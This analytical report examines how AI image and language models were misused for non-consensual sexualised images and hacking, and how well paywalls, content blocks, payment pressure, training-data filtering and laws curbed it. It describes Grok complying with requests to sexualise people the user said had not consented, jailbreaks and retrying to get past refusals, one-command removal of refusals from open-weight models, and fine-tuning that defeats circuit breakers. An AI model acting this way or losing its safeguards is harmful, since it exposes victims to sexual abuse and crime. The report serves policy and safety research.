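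The paywall also didn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Users without a subscription could no longer ask the account to undress a stranger or to put a hat on a dog. On Anderljung and Hazell's targetedness ratio, the paywall scores about 1 if paying and non-paying users wanted the same mix of images. Nolan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* that critics called the change "insulting". AI Forensics complained that X had made money from the restriction instead of removing the capability.

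One advantage of a paywall over a content filter is that payment leaves a record of who made the request. DW, the German broadcaster, describes the limit as a way to prevent anonymous abuse, and the Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* proposes using payment to track offenders. These records would reduce attempts only if users expected someone to act on them. Musk had said on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, and X suspended some accounts. The remaining subscribers were still making more than 1,500 of these images an hour.

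### The effect of the content block

On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped Grok's public account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the restriction applied to subscribers too. In countries where such images are illegal, X also blocked users from generating them from scratch.

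AI Forensics found that people in minimal clothing appeared in around half of the account's images between 25 December and 1 January, but in fewer than 10% on 13–14 January. Their share fell by at least 80%, about as much as the paywall reduced their number. The two effects would multiply, so if the account's total output stayed at 22% of its earlier level while the sexualised share fell from 53% to 10%, about 4% of the original number of sexualised images would remain.

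The content block was much better targeted because it still allowed most other edits, but it had obvious gaps. Conger and colleagues found that after the block, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

It is hard to attribute the whole fall to the announced block, because AI Forensics took its later sample on the day before the announcement and the day of it. X had probably begun restricting content earlier without announcing it. If it began before Oh's later count, the restriction would account for some of the fall attributed above to the paywall.

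The trend may also have been dying out. Requests had peaked a week before the paywall, and *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of 169,137 exchanges of all kinds with the account, found that most users prompted it only once. But Oh's count was still about 185,000 sexualised images a day on 7 January, near the average for the whole surge, and a fading trend would not obviously explain an 80% fall within the next few days. Bad publicity is a more plausible rival explanation. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, the British regulator followed on 12 January, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on the same day. Some users may have stopped because they feared prosecution, or because the joke had become shameful.

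The size of each effect remains uncertain because no similar platform kept the old rules for comparison. The fall in the sexualised share is probably better evidence than the fall in the number of images. A content block should lower that share, whereas a general loss of interest in Grok would reduce the number of images without necessarily changing their content.

X did not disclose how the block worked, but it was probably a serving-side control rather than a change in Grok's disposition. TechSpot reported that an attempt to use Grok for this purpose in Britain produced the message "Unfortunately I can't generate that kind of image." A model's parameters do not change with the user's location, so the host must have been adding a location-based filter or instruction. As with a classifier, X could switch the block on for one service and leave it off for another.

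### Grok's behaviour away from the public account

That is what X appears to have done at first. Nine reporters tested the Grok chatbot for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), submitting fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions and made up stories in which the person pictured had not consented. The full results appear in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*:

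| Test dates | Prompts | Sexualised images produced |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the 45 successful attempts in January's first round, the reporters had told Grok that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. When Grok failed to produce an image in either round, it often gave a generic error or a picture of someone else. It called the request inappropriate in only seven cases. The lower success rate in late January might reflect a change at xAI, but with so few prompts it could also be chance.

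The reporters did not ask for full nudity. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok usually refused such requests on X but would edit photographs to show people in revealing clothes. Grok's own website and app were more permissive, and AI Forensics describes images and videos made there as "vastly more explicit" than those on X. In January it analysed two thousand conversations with Grok, and the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. The brief does not present these conversations as a random sample, so the finding does not show that most conversations with Grok are sexual.

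Someone who wanted a humiliating picture of a colleague was almost as likely to get usable help after the January restrictions as before, because he could make the picture in private and post it himself. The restrictions mainly affected people who would ask for an image in a public reply but would not go to another app, and the size of the fall on X suggests there were many of them.

### Permissiveness, ease, audience and imitation

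A permissive model was necessary for the surge but not sufficient. Grok had complied with such requests since at least May, yet its account posted only about 35,000 images of all kinds a day in the nine days before Musk's bikini picture. Output then rose about fourteenfold, and nothing in the timeline suggests that Grok had suddenly become more permissive. Instead, requests had become easier to make, and people saw more users making them.

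The effects of one-click editing and imitation are hard to separate because X launched the feature only two days before Musk's post, but the published totals allow a guess. The CCDH counted 4.6 million images from 29 December, and the New York Times counted more than 4.4 million from 31 December, a difference of up to 200,000. If both used the same counting method, the account posted up to 100,000 images a day between the launch and Musk's post, compared with perhaps 15,000 to 25,000 a day in the week before the launch. That would mean a severalfold increase after the launch and another after Musk's post. But the first increase overlaps with the rise in requests that The Quint saw on 27 December, and rounding in either total could greatly change its estimated size.

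Conger and colleagues write that interest "exploded" on the day Musk posted. People also learned from each other, because every request and its result were public, so anyone reading a thread could see that Grok would comply and what to type. Bouchaud found that 8,500 users had requested the 20,000 images in the sample, or between two and three images each on average. This looks more like many people trying something out than a few committed abusers, although some people put in more effort. A January 2026 news report listed in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* describes a Telegram channel whose members repeatedly jailbroke Grok.

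Public replies affect the harm per image as well as the number of images. Grok published its fake pictures automatically, often directly under the victim's own post, whereas someone using a private tool has to decide whether and where to publish. Most of Grok's replies reach few people; *Asking Grok* found a median of 44 views across all topics. But Tenbarge describes one reply, viewed more than 700,000 times, in which Grok had removed three women's headscarves and put the women in partly see-through dresses. An image seen by only a few people can also do serious damage if they are the victim's friends. Some images also remained online. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the CCDH found 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on 15 January.

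### Other companies' chatbots

Reuters ran the same or nearly the same prompts through ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. In the phishing tests described earlier, chatbots from the same three companies had complied when given mild pretexts. The difference fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about missing context, because this time the reporters told the chatbots that the person in the picture did not consent. The test doesn't show how often the three would have refused a request to put someone in a bikini if the prompt hadn't mentioned consent.

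Even when a user said nothing about consent, X had a record of which account had posted a photograph and which account had asked to edit it, information that a standalone chatbot lacks. X could therefore have refused edits of other people's photographs by default while still letting users edit their own. Neither the model nor an ordinary content filter could make that decision well without the platform's information.

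Refusals probably helped the other companies avoid a similar surge, but none of these studies measured misuse of their tools in the same weeks. Their chatbots also lacked an account that posted edited pictures under strangers' photographs. Because they differed from Grok in both disposition and distribution, the comparison cannot show how much each difference contributed.

### Investigations of the platform and the developer

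The British and European investigations mainly concern X as a platform, partly because the laws behind them were written for services that host users' posts.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened its investigation of X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. By its update of 14 October 2026, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but had not reached a provisional finding. It is deciding whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, made reporting easy and moderated reported posts adequately. None of these duties concerns how xAI trained Grok. Ofcom says it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service because the Act does not fully cover chatbots.

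Ofcom did get changes to the standalone Grok service without a formal case. It says the company restricted the service "at that time" to stop people generating or viewing images of real people in revealing clothing. Ofcom gives no exact date, and reporters in Britain and the United States were still obtaining such images on 27–28 January, so the restriction either came later or worked poorly at first. The company has since blocked pornographic image generation on the service for users with British internet addresses.

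The European Commission announced its own investigation of X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and gender-based violence. AI Forensics argues that these requirements cover Grok as a feature of X but not Grok's own website and apps, so pressure on X could leave the same capability available there. It suggests using the EU's AI Act to regulate the developer, xAI. The company signed the safety chapter of a voluntary code under that Act, which commits it to identifying risks from non-consensual intimate images. The EU's separate ban on nudification tools, covered in the next section, targets the capability more directly.

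California's attorney general took a different approach on 14 January and opened an investigation into xAI itself. Whether a regulator targets the developer or the platform matters less than usual here, because one company owns both the model and the platform and can change either in response. It would matter much more if X had licensed its image editor from an outside developer. A regulator with power only over the platform could then order X to remove the button but could not make the developer change the model.

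## Nudify services and the businesses that support them

A nudify service turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude image of them. X's restrictions on Grok in January 2026 did not affect these services, because their operators choose their own image models and decide what those models may produce. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research charity, found 181 websites that would make sexualised images or videos from an uploaded photograph (*Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem*, 2026). Together, the sites had about 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. That figure probably counts a person once for each site they visited. Some of the sites are also general face-swapping or editing tools without safeguards, so the number of people who came to make fake nudes must be lower.

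Nudify services rarely refuse a customer's request, so preventing this misuse depends on the businesses that support them and on which pictures the image model's developer used to train it.

### How a service works

According to ISD, nudify tools typically run on open-weight image models such as Stability AI's Stable Diffusion or Black Forest Labs' Flux. These models start from random noise and remove it step by step until the picture fits a text description. They can also redraw one part of an existing picture, which is called inpainting. When a tool redraws someone's clothing this way, the face and background stay the same, so it needs only one photograph.

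People who want many pictures of the same person often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Ordinary retraining adjusts all of a model's parameters, whereas LoRA leaves them alone and trains a small addition. If *W* is the grid of numbers in one layer of the model, the altered layer is

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* is a tall, narrow grid and *A* a short, wide one. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, *B* and *A* might be 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, which makes 16,000 numbers to train instead of a million. The result is a small file that anyone with the same base model can download and add. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found that such a file can need as few as 20 pictures of a person, 15 minutes and a good home computer.

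Someone who wants to sell fake nudes also needs a website, a way to take money and a supply of customers. Other companies provide most of this:

| Link in the chain | Who could intervene | What they have done |
|---|---|---|
| Base image model | Developers such as Stability AI | Stability AI filtered sexual images out of one version's training data, then apparently went back |
| Files for one person's likeness | Model-sharing sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face | Civitai banned them in May 2025; users copied thousands to Hugging Face |
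| Web delivery and domain names | Cloudflare, Vercel, Namecheap | Many nudify sites still used them in 2026 |
| Sign-in | Google | Six of ten leading sites still offered Google sign-in in late 2025 |
| Payment | Card processors, cryptocurrency firms, Telegram | A card processor cut off Civitai; nudify sites still have several ways to collect money |
| Phone apps | Apple and Google | Nudify apps had disappeared from ISD's store searches by June 2026 |
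| Chat bots | Telegram | ISD still found at least 36 nudify bots in its 2026 research |
| Advertising | Meta | Meta sued an advertiser, but thousands more ads ran |

ISD found no evidence that the mainstream hosting and payment companies knew what these customers were selling.

### Likeness files on Civitai

Civitai is a website where people share image models and add-on files. By November 2024 it had about 3 million registered users and at least 12 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026).

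Hawkins and colleagues collected all 34,439 models on Civitai that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. Almost all were meant to produce realistic pictures of a real person. Together they had been downloaded 14.9 million times, and 80% were LoRA files. The researchers also took 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux variants from Civitai and Hugging Face, excluding those with few downloads, and labelled each by hand from its name and description. About 2,080 were for making pictures of identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women. Civitai hosted nine in ten of these models, so a rule change at one company could affect most of the public supply.

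The hundred most downloaded files mainly depicted actresses and singers, but some targets were barely public figures. Uploaders had tagged 1,165 of the "Celebrity" files with Instagram, and one of the women depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Private people are probably underrepresented, since someone who makes a file of a classmate has little reason to publish it.

These numbers do not measure how many fake nudes people made. Someone who downloads a likeness file may make thousands of pictures with it or none, and the file can also make harmless pictures. Only 14.5% of the files were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% were tagged "nude", but uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people. Hawkins and colleagues point out that this rule applied to the example pictures on the site but not to what a file could produce once downloaded.

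Few uploaders can have done this for money, since tips for all the "Celebrity" files came to about $1,500, or roughly four cents per file. Civitai also let users offer payment for a particular file or picture. Ghosh and colleagues examined 4,847 of these "bounties" from October 2023 to January 2025 and confirmed that 323 were for the likeness of a real person, usually a female celebrity.

Uploads of likeness files jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released Flux. By December, 44% of new Flux LoRA files on Civitai were made to depict real people. Stable Diffusion, an adequate base model, had been available for two years by then, so the release of a better one seems to have increased this use.

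### Stable Diffusion without sexual images

Stability AI has tried removing the capability from the base model. This is more thorough than training the model to refuse, because users have to teach it to draw something that was rare in its training data, rather than simply undo a learned behaviour.

The first versions of Stable Diffusion, released from August 2022, had learned from loosely filtered web images that included pornography. For version 2.0, released that November, Stability AI ran the training images through a filter for adult content. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, later counted the variants of each generation on Civitai:

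| Version | Sexual images in training data | Variants tagged as adult | Adult variants per non-adult variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x (2022) | Yes | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| 2.x (from November 2022) | Filtered | 186 | 0.20 |
| XL (July 2023) | Probably | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The number of adult variants fell about 200-fold between versions 1 and 2. Non-adult variants also fell about 80-fold, from about 76,000 to only 930 (the third column divided by the fourth). Most of the drop in adult variants therefore happened because people made far fewer variants of version 2 for nearly every purpose. The filter had a smaller effect on the mix of uses among those who stayed, reducing the adult share from about a third of all variants to a sixth.

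The filter may have driven people away from version 2. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user saying that people had abandoned version 2.0 because it could not make sexual content. Another user complained that it was also bad at celebrities and artists, so the lack of sexual content was not the only reason. Users who disliked version 2 could keep using version 1, because Stability AI had no way to recall the copies they had downloaded. The filter therefore probably prevented few fake nudes, even though it made version 2 much less useful for creating them.

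Stability AI then seems to have given in and trained the XL version on sexual images again. Kamachee and colleagues infer this from the return of adult variants, although the company's technical report does not give details. A developer that filters its training data when others do not risks losing users to a competitor or, in this case, to its own earlier product.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that filtering is still useful once an unfiltered model is in circulation, because extra effort deters some people even if it cannot stop everyone. The jump after Flux supports their argument, because it suggests that people who want realistic fakes move to better models as they appear, and a developer can still filter the next one. This now matters most for video. Among ten open-weight video models, Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 62% of the adult search results on Civitai and a site that archives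 its content. Alibaba says it filtered Wan's training data for sexual content but gives almost no details, so the filter may have been weak, or users may have trained the capability back in.

OpenAI's DALL-E 2, also released in 2022, offers a comparison because nobody could download the model. OpenAI filtered the training data, screened prompts and pictures, and suspended suspicious users. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used DALL-E 2 at scale to make fake nudes of particular individuals. The filtered data and controlled access may both have helped prevent this, but the comparison cannot separate their effects.

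Stability AI later changed its licence terms to prohibit sexually explicit content from 31 July 2025, and Civitai announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it was removing the company's core models from Civitai's own image generator. A licence can change what a business offers publicly, but Stability AI cannot see what someone does with a copy of a model on their own computer.

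### Civitai loses its card processor

Civitai tightened its content rules, including those on real people, when payment companies threatened its income. On 23 April 2025 it banned several kinds of extreme content. It also stopped creators earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. Civitai still lost its processor and therefore paused card payments from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

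Civitai then banned all models designed to reproduce real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* quotes the company as saying that the change was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, so payment pressure may not have been the only cause, but the payment companies set the deadline. The site depended on card payments even though the model files it hosted earned almost nothing.

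Civitai left the banned files available to their uploaders for a short period, and volunteers had already begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord. They re-uploaded more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Kamachee and colleagues cite later reporting that Hugging Face left some of the models up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

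Five thousand is about a seventh of the 34,439 files that Hawkins and colleagues counted. The volunteers may have saved the most popular ones first, and other archives hold more. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) studied 23,947 image models from eight sites. Each model's description advertised uses that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. About 12% of the models had been banned by their original site but were still available through CivArchive, an index of copies with no published content rules. Most of the models were for sexual content or copyrighted characters, and only 935 were for the likenesses of real people, so the 12% may not hold for those.

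CivArchive gained a large batch of these models from Civitai on 24 April 2025, the day after the first rule change. Wang and colleagues call this a migration and suggest that the new rules influenced developers' choice of site. A bulk import by archivists seems at least as likely, since every such model on CivArchive was copied from elsewhere. Civitai itself gained 451 new such models in April and 446 in May, so the April rules did not deter uploaders. These counts are weak evidence about the effect of the ban on real people, because it came only in late May.

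*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much sharing continued elsewhere. It analysed 282,154 comments from June to November 2025 in a long-running thread about fake nudes on the message board 4chan, and found 156 LoRA files, fewer than 30 a month, for 141 female celebrities. Civitai had received almost 2,400 new "Celebrity" models in December 2024. The thread is only one of many places to share files, and researchers can't see private Telegram groups, so the true fall was smaller than this comparison implies. But if most of the uploading had moved to forums, one of the busiest would probably have shown far more of it.

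The ban therefore seems to have made new likeness files much scarcer in public, but people who knew where to look could still get many old ones. Newcomers could also still ask for help. In more than half of the cases where a user became a creator, Medeiros and colleagues found a link to people who posted guides and answered questions. None of these counts measures how many fake images people made before and after the ban, and Civitai has not published traffic or revenue figures that would show what the dispute cost it.

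### The websites that sell fake nudes

Most customers of a nudify website never handle a likeness file. The most discussed nudify model on 4chan was mentioned 1,049 times there but only 18 times on the Reddit forums that Medeiros and colleagues studied. Advertisements for ready-made services were common on those forums. Civitai's ban probably had little effect on people who upload a photograph and pay for the result.

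Nudify sites charge low prices. ISD found that they usually give away one to five pictures, then charge 10 to 50 cents each or sell a subscription for $10 to $20 a month. One site claimed that it had paid $2.6 million to affiliates, people who earn a commission for bringing in customers. If that is true, affiliates brought in at least $6.5 million, since they received at most 40% of the revenue.

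*AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Lakatos, Indicator, 2025) examined 85 of these websites. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. ISD's larger survey a year later found that 104 of 181 sites used Cloudflare and another 28 used Vercel. A few companies could therefore disrupt many sites at once, but ISD warns that operators can quickly move to another provider. Google's sign-in is even easier to replace, because a site can ask customers to choose a password. Losing it would mostly discourage people who hesitate to give an unfamiliar site their details.

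Operators also prepare for losing a site. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) found overlapping company names and near-identical designs across Clothoff, one of the best-known nudify services, and three others. ISD found at least twelve groups of sites with shared operators among the 28 sites it examined most closely. One of the busiest services was registered in both England and Belize, but its terms of service specified Estonian law.

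This makes lawsuits against individual operators slow and their effects hard to measure. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024. Lakatos notes that some nudify sites have since shut down but the industry as a whole adapted. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) put visits to ten leading sites at more than 10 million in October 2025, 4% higher than six months earlier. Clothoff's main address had 1.98 million visits that month, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Some of those visitors may have come from sites that had closed. Overall traffic to the leading sites shows no lasting fall, although it might have grown faster without the closures.

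Payment pressure has also worked less well here than on Civitai. Many of the 181 sites displayed Stripe, Square, PayPal and card logos, but ISD did not confirm that the sites could use those services. ISD followed the payment process on 28 sites and found apparent card payments that went through cryptocurrency companies. At least four sites accepted Telegram Stars, a currency that people buy through Apple's or Google's app store and spend inside Telegram. One site with more than a million visits a month recruited "dealers" to collect money through their personal Venmo, Cash App or Revolut accounts, advertising earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

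Civitai could not easily do any of this. It had venture capital investors and many legitimate users, so it needed ordinary card payments and was willing to change its rules to keep them. A nudify site sells only nudified images, so it cannot satisfy a payment company by removing part of its content. Cutting off card payments still makes paying more awkward and may lose the site some customers, but neither ISD nor Indicator measured how many.

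### Advertising and app stores

Meta announced in June 2025 that it was suing a company that had advertised nudify apps on its services. Indicator found more than 25,000 nudify ads on Facebook and Instagram that year, at least 9,156 of them from 10 September onwards. Even if that count ran to the end of December, the rate was about 2,500 ads a month, compared with about 1,900 a month earlier in the year. These figures depend on how thoroughly Indicator searched, but they are not evidence that the lawsuit reduced the advertising.

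Fewer ads might not have reduced visits by much anyway. ISD broke down 161 million visits to the ten most popular sites between December 2025 and February 2026:

| How visitors arrived | Share of visits |
|---|---|
| Typed the address or used a bookmark | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 25.0% |
| Links from other websites | 16.1% |
| Social media | 3.6% |
| Display advertising | 2.7% |

These shares understate the importance of advertising, because someone who finds a site through an ad may later return to it directly, repeatedly. They also leave out ads that send people to an app. Even so, search engines look like a more promising place to intervene, since they bring in about nine times as many visits as display ads. YouTube sent 1.8 million visitors in three months, more than any other social network. ISD easily found videos there that promoted nudify apps, despite YouTube's rules against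 linking to such material.

Apple and Google can hide an app from almost every phone user at once. In March 2026 ISD easily found nudify apps in both stores with common search terms. In June the same searches no longer produced them, and ISD concludes that both companies had acted. ISD did not measure downloads or whether former users switched to websites and Telegram bots. App stores can also put pressure on companies that make general-purpose products. Apple threatened to remove Grok from its store over sexualised deepfakes, according to an NBC News report listed in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*.

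### What the law covers

Three recent laws apply to different links in the chain:

| Law | Whom it mainly binds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban in force from 2 December 2026 | Companies that offer the tool | Prohibits AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without consent |
| US Take It Down Act (2025) | People who publish the images, and platforms that host them | Makes publication a crime and requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request |
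| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The person who wants the image | Makes it an offence to create such an image of an adult, or ask for one, without consent |

The American removal duty can reduce the harm from an image, but only after someone has published it and the victim has found it. The British offence applies earlier and covers images that nobody shares. It may deter people who fear prosecution, although the police are unlikely to learn about an image that stays on its maker's computer. Medeiros and colleagues argue that laws against making or sharing images do not deter the people who distribute the tools. Many of the forum members they studied knew about the laws and were not worried.

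Britain also requires pornographic sites to check visitors' ages, a duty that falls directly on nudify operators. ISD found that 163 of the 181 sites it studied were accessible from the UK in April 2026, and only two of those verified age.

The EU ban covers purpose-built nudify services, services without sufficient protection against this use, and deliberate use of AI to make such images, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). A general image editor can therefore stay on the market if its provider takes adequate precautions. It is less clear how the ban treats someone who shares a likeness file, which cannot make a picture without a base model. The European Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027. Victims must also be identifiable for the ban to apply, and Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) reports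 a digital rights advocate's concern that this makes protection harder to get.

Companies that break the EU ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A German think tank found that nine of the ten most popular nudify websites in the EU were still accessible on the ban's first day, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. One day is too short to judge the ban, but enforcement may be slow because Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities responsible for it, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

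An operator registered in Belize may ignore a European fine, but Apple, Google and Meta cannot. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that the Commission wrote to all three on the day the ban began, using its powers under the Digital Services Act to ask what they were doing to keep nudify apps out of their app stores, search results and social networks.

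## Open-weight language models, which developers cannot control after release

Stability AI could not recall downloaded copies of Stable Diffusion, and developers cannot recall copies of language models whose weights (parameters) are public, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Anyone can download a free chatbot that refuses very little. Many criminals still go to considerable trouble to use hosted models, which refuse some of their requests and whose owners can ban them.

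### What remains after release

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up access checks, monitoring, bans and the ability to repair a weak safeguard for every user at once, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A company that rents out access to an open-weight model can still monitor its own customers, but those customers can switch to another host or run the model on their own machines. Releasing a safer version does not prevent misuse by people who keep using the old one.

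After release, the only safeguards left are in the weights. These include trained dispositions, such as refusals, and gaps in the model's knowledge, which are much harder to undo than the dispositions.

### Models without refusals

A little further training can remove a model's refusals, as described earlier, because the model still has the knowledge it needs to answer. Sometimes this training is unnecessary. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but retrying a few times got past the refusals. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped British and American government testers with offensive hacking without refusing.

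*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the AI security company 10a Labs, found 3,471 original models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026 whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals. Removing refusals required some understanding of a model's internal workings until November 2025, when a free program reduced the job to a single command. People published about 89 of these altered models a month in the 22 months before the program's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of people or groups publishing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

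The program probably does not explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of new altered models in early 2026, which leaves about 155 a month made in other ways, still well above the old rate. (A fifth of the altered models came with no information about the technique, so some of the 155 may belong to the program too.)

Other people then compress the altered models so that they run on ordinary computers. 10a Labs counted 8,164 of these compressed copies, about 2.4 for each altered model, so deleting an altered model does little to reduce the supply. 10a Labs calls this step the narrowest point in the supply chain because three accounts made 52% of the copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs says further copies remain elsewhere but does not count them. Compressing a model is largely automatic, so other accounts could probably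 replace these three fairly quickly.

The best download figures come from *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), which identified 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The most popular, with 20 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, which is an original release by the French company Mistral AI, not an altered version. Each of the top ten had at least 2.5 million downloads, so together they made up at least 23% of the total, and the typical altered model must have far fewer than 15,461. The number of downloads also differs from the number of users, since one person or program can download the same file many times.

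Even "uncensored" models do not comply with every unsafe request. Sokhansanj's 2025 survey, which 10a Labs cites, found that they complied with 74.1%.

Download counts and model counts don't measure misuse. 10a Labs came a little closer by searching the code-sharing site GitHub for software that used or recommended these models. It found 1,643 applications, and GPT-5 classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers had designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful ends. Nobody checked the classifications by hand, so the 25% is a rough estimate.

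The number of these applications grew from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, as Ollama matured. Ollama is software that installs and runs a model on a personal computer with one command, and it appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications, compared with 14% for direct downloads from Hugging Face. The program that made altered models so easy to produce came months after the growth sped up. Software developers already had plenty of models without refusals, and they seem to have used them more once installation became easy. Installation tools therefore affect the use of open-weight models too, even though no host controls these models.

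### A model that never learned the dangerous biology

Developers can also filter a language model's training text, much as Stability AI filtered its images. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some of the models, they first removed biology text that could help someone make a weapon.

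They filtered the text in two steps:

1. A program searched each document for terms from a list that another language model had drawn up from specialist biology papers. More than nine in ten documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those that it judged to be about the dangerous topics.

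The strictest version skipped the second step and discarded every document the word search flagged, about 8% of those in the main phase of training. Filtering increased the computation required by less than 1%.

O'Brien and colleagues then asked the models questions about biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model could not compare the options. On that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects other than biology.

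The more important test was whether further training could restore the removed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted relearning it. Earlier methods of protecting open-weight models had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of these methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Further training on harmless encyclopaedia articles alone was enough to disable it quickly, but had no effect on the filtered models.

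This result has limits. The attack used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the amount used in the original training, and took about 17 hours on two specialised processors. A well-funded group could train for much longer, and the experiment did not establish how much training would be enough. The models were also small by current standards, and knowing the answers to such questions is different from being able to do the laboratory work.

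Filtering also did not prevent models from using information that someone gave them. When the researchers gave the filtered models a summary of the relevant paper, the models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but no combination of defences held up when someone both trained the model further and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can find the right text can also read it without a model, so the model may add little. This applies more to a trained biologist than to a novice who needs the paper explained.

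Filtering training data limits a model's capability without changing its disposition, so a filtered model may be willing to help but lack the necessary knowledge. Filtering is also not deployment infrastructure, because it happens before release and needs no host to maintain it. It lowers the chance of getting usable help from the open-weight model itself, which monitoring by other companies cannot do.

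Honest biologists also lose access to the same knowledge. A company that hosts its model could restore access for trusted users by letting the model search a restricted database, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot restore it for those users alone.

Filtering training data seems less promising against hacking. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that many attacks depend more on general reasoning and programming ability than on memorised examples. A developer could remove every known piece of malware from the data and still have a model that can find mistakes in code. Removing the ability to program would make the model useless to most of its customers.

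### Why criminals still use hosted models

If a free model without refusals met the needs of most criminals, refusals by hosted models would hardly matter to them, and they would have stopped using those models by now.

Xanthorox, a hacking service sold on underground forums, was advertised as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI". The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that the service actually ran on several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini. Google disabled the accounts involved. Customers who thought they had escaped monitoring had therefore been sending their requests to companies that could detect the misuse and cut them off. The same edition concludes that criminals and state hackers struggle to develop their own models.

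State hackers also use hosted models, even ones that refuse some of their requests. A China-based group that Google calls UNC795 used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research for its break-ins. Gemini refused to help the group create prohibited tools, but the group evidently still found its other help useful. Much of what hackers need is ordinary programming help, and models usually fulfil such dual-use requests.

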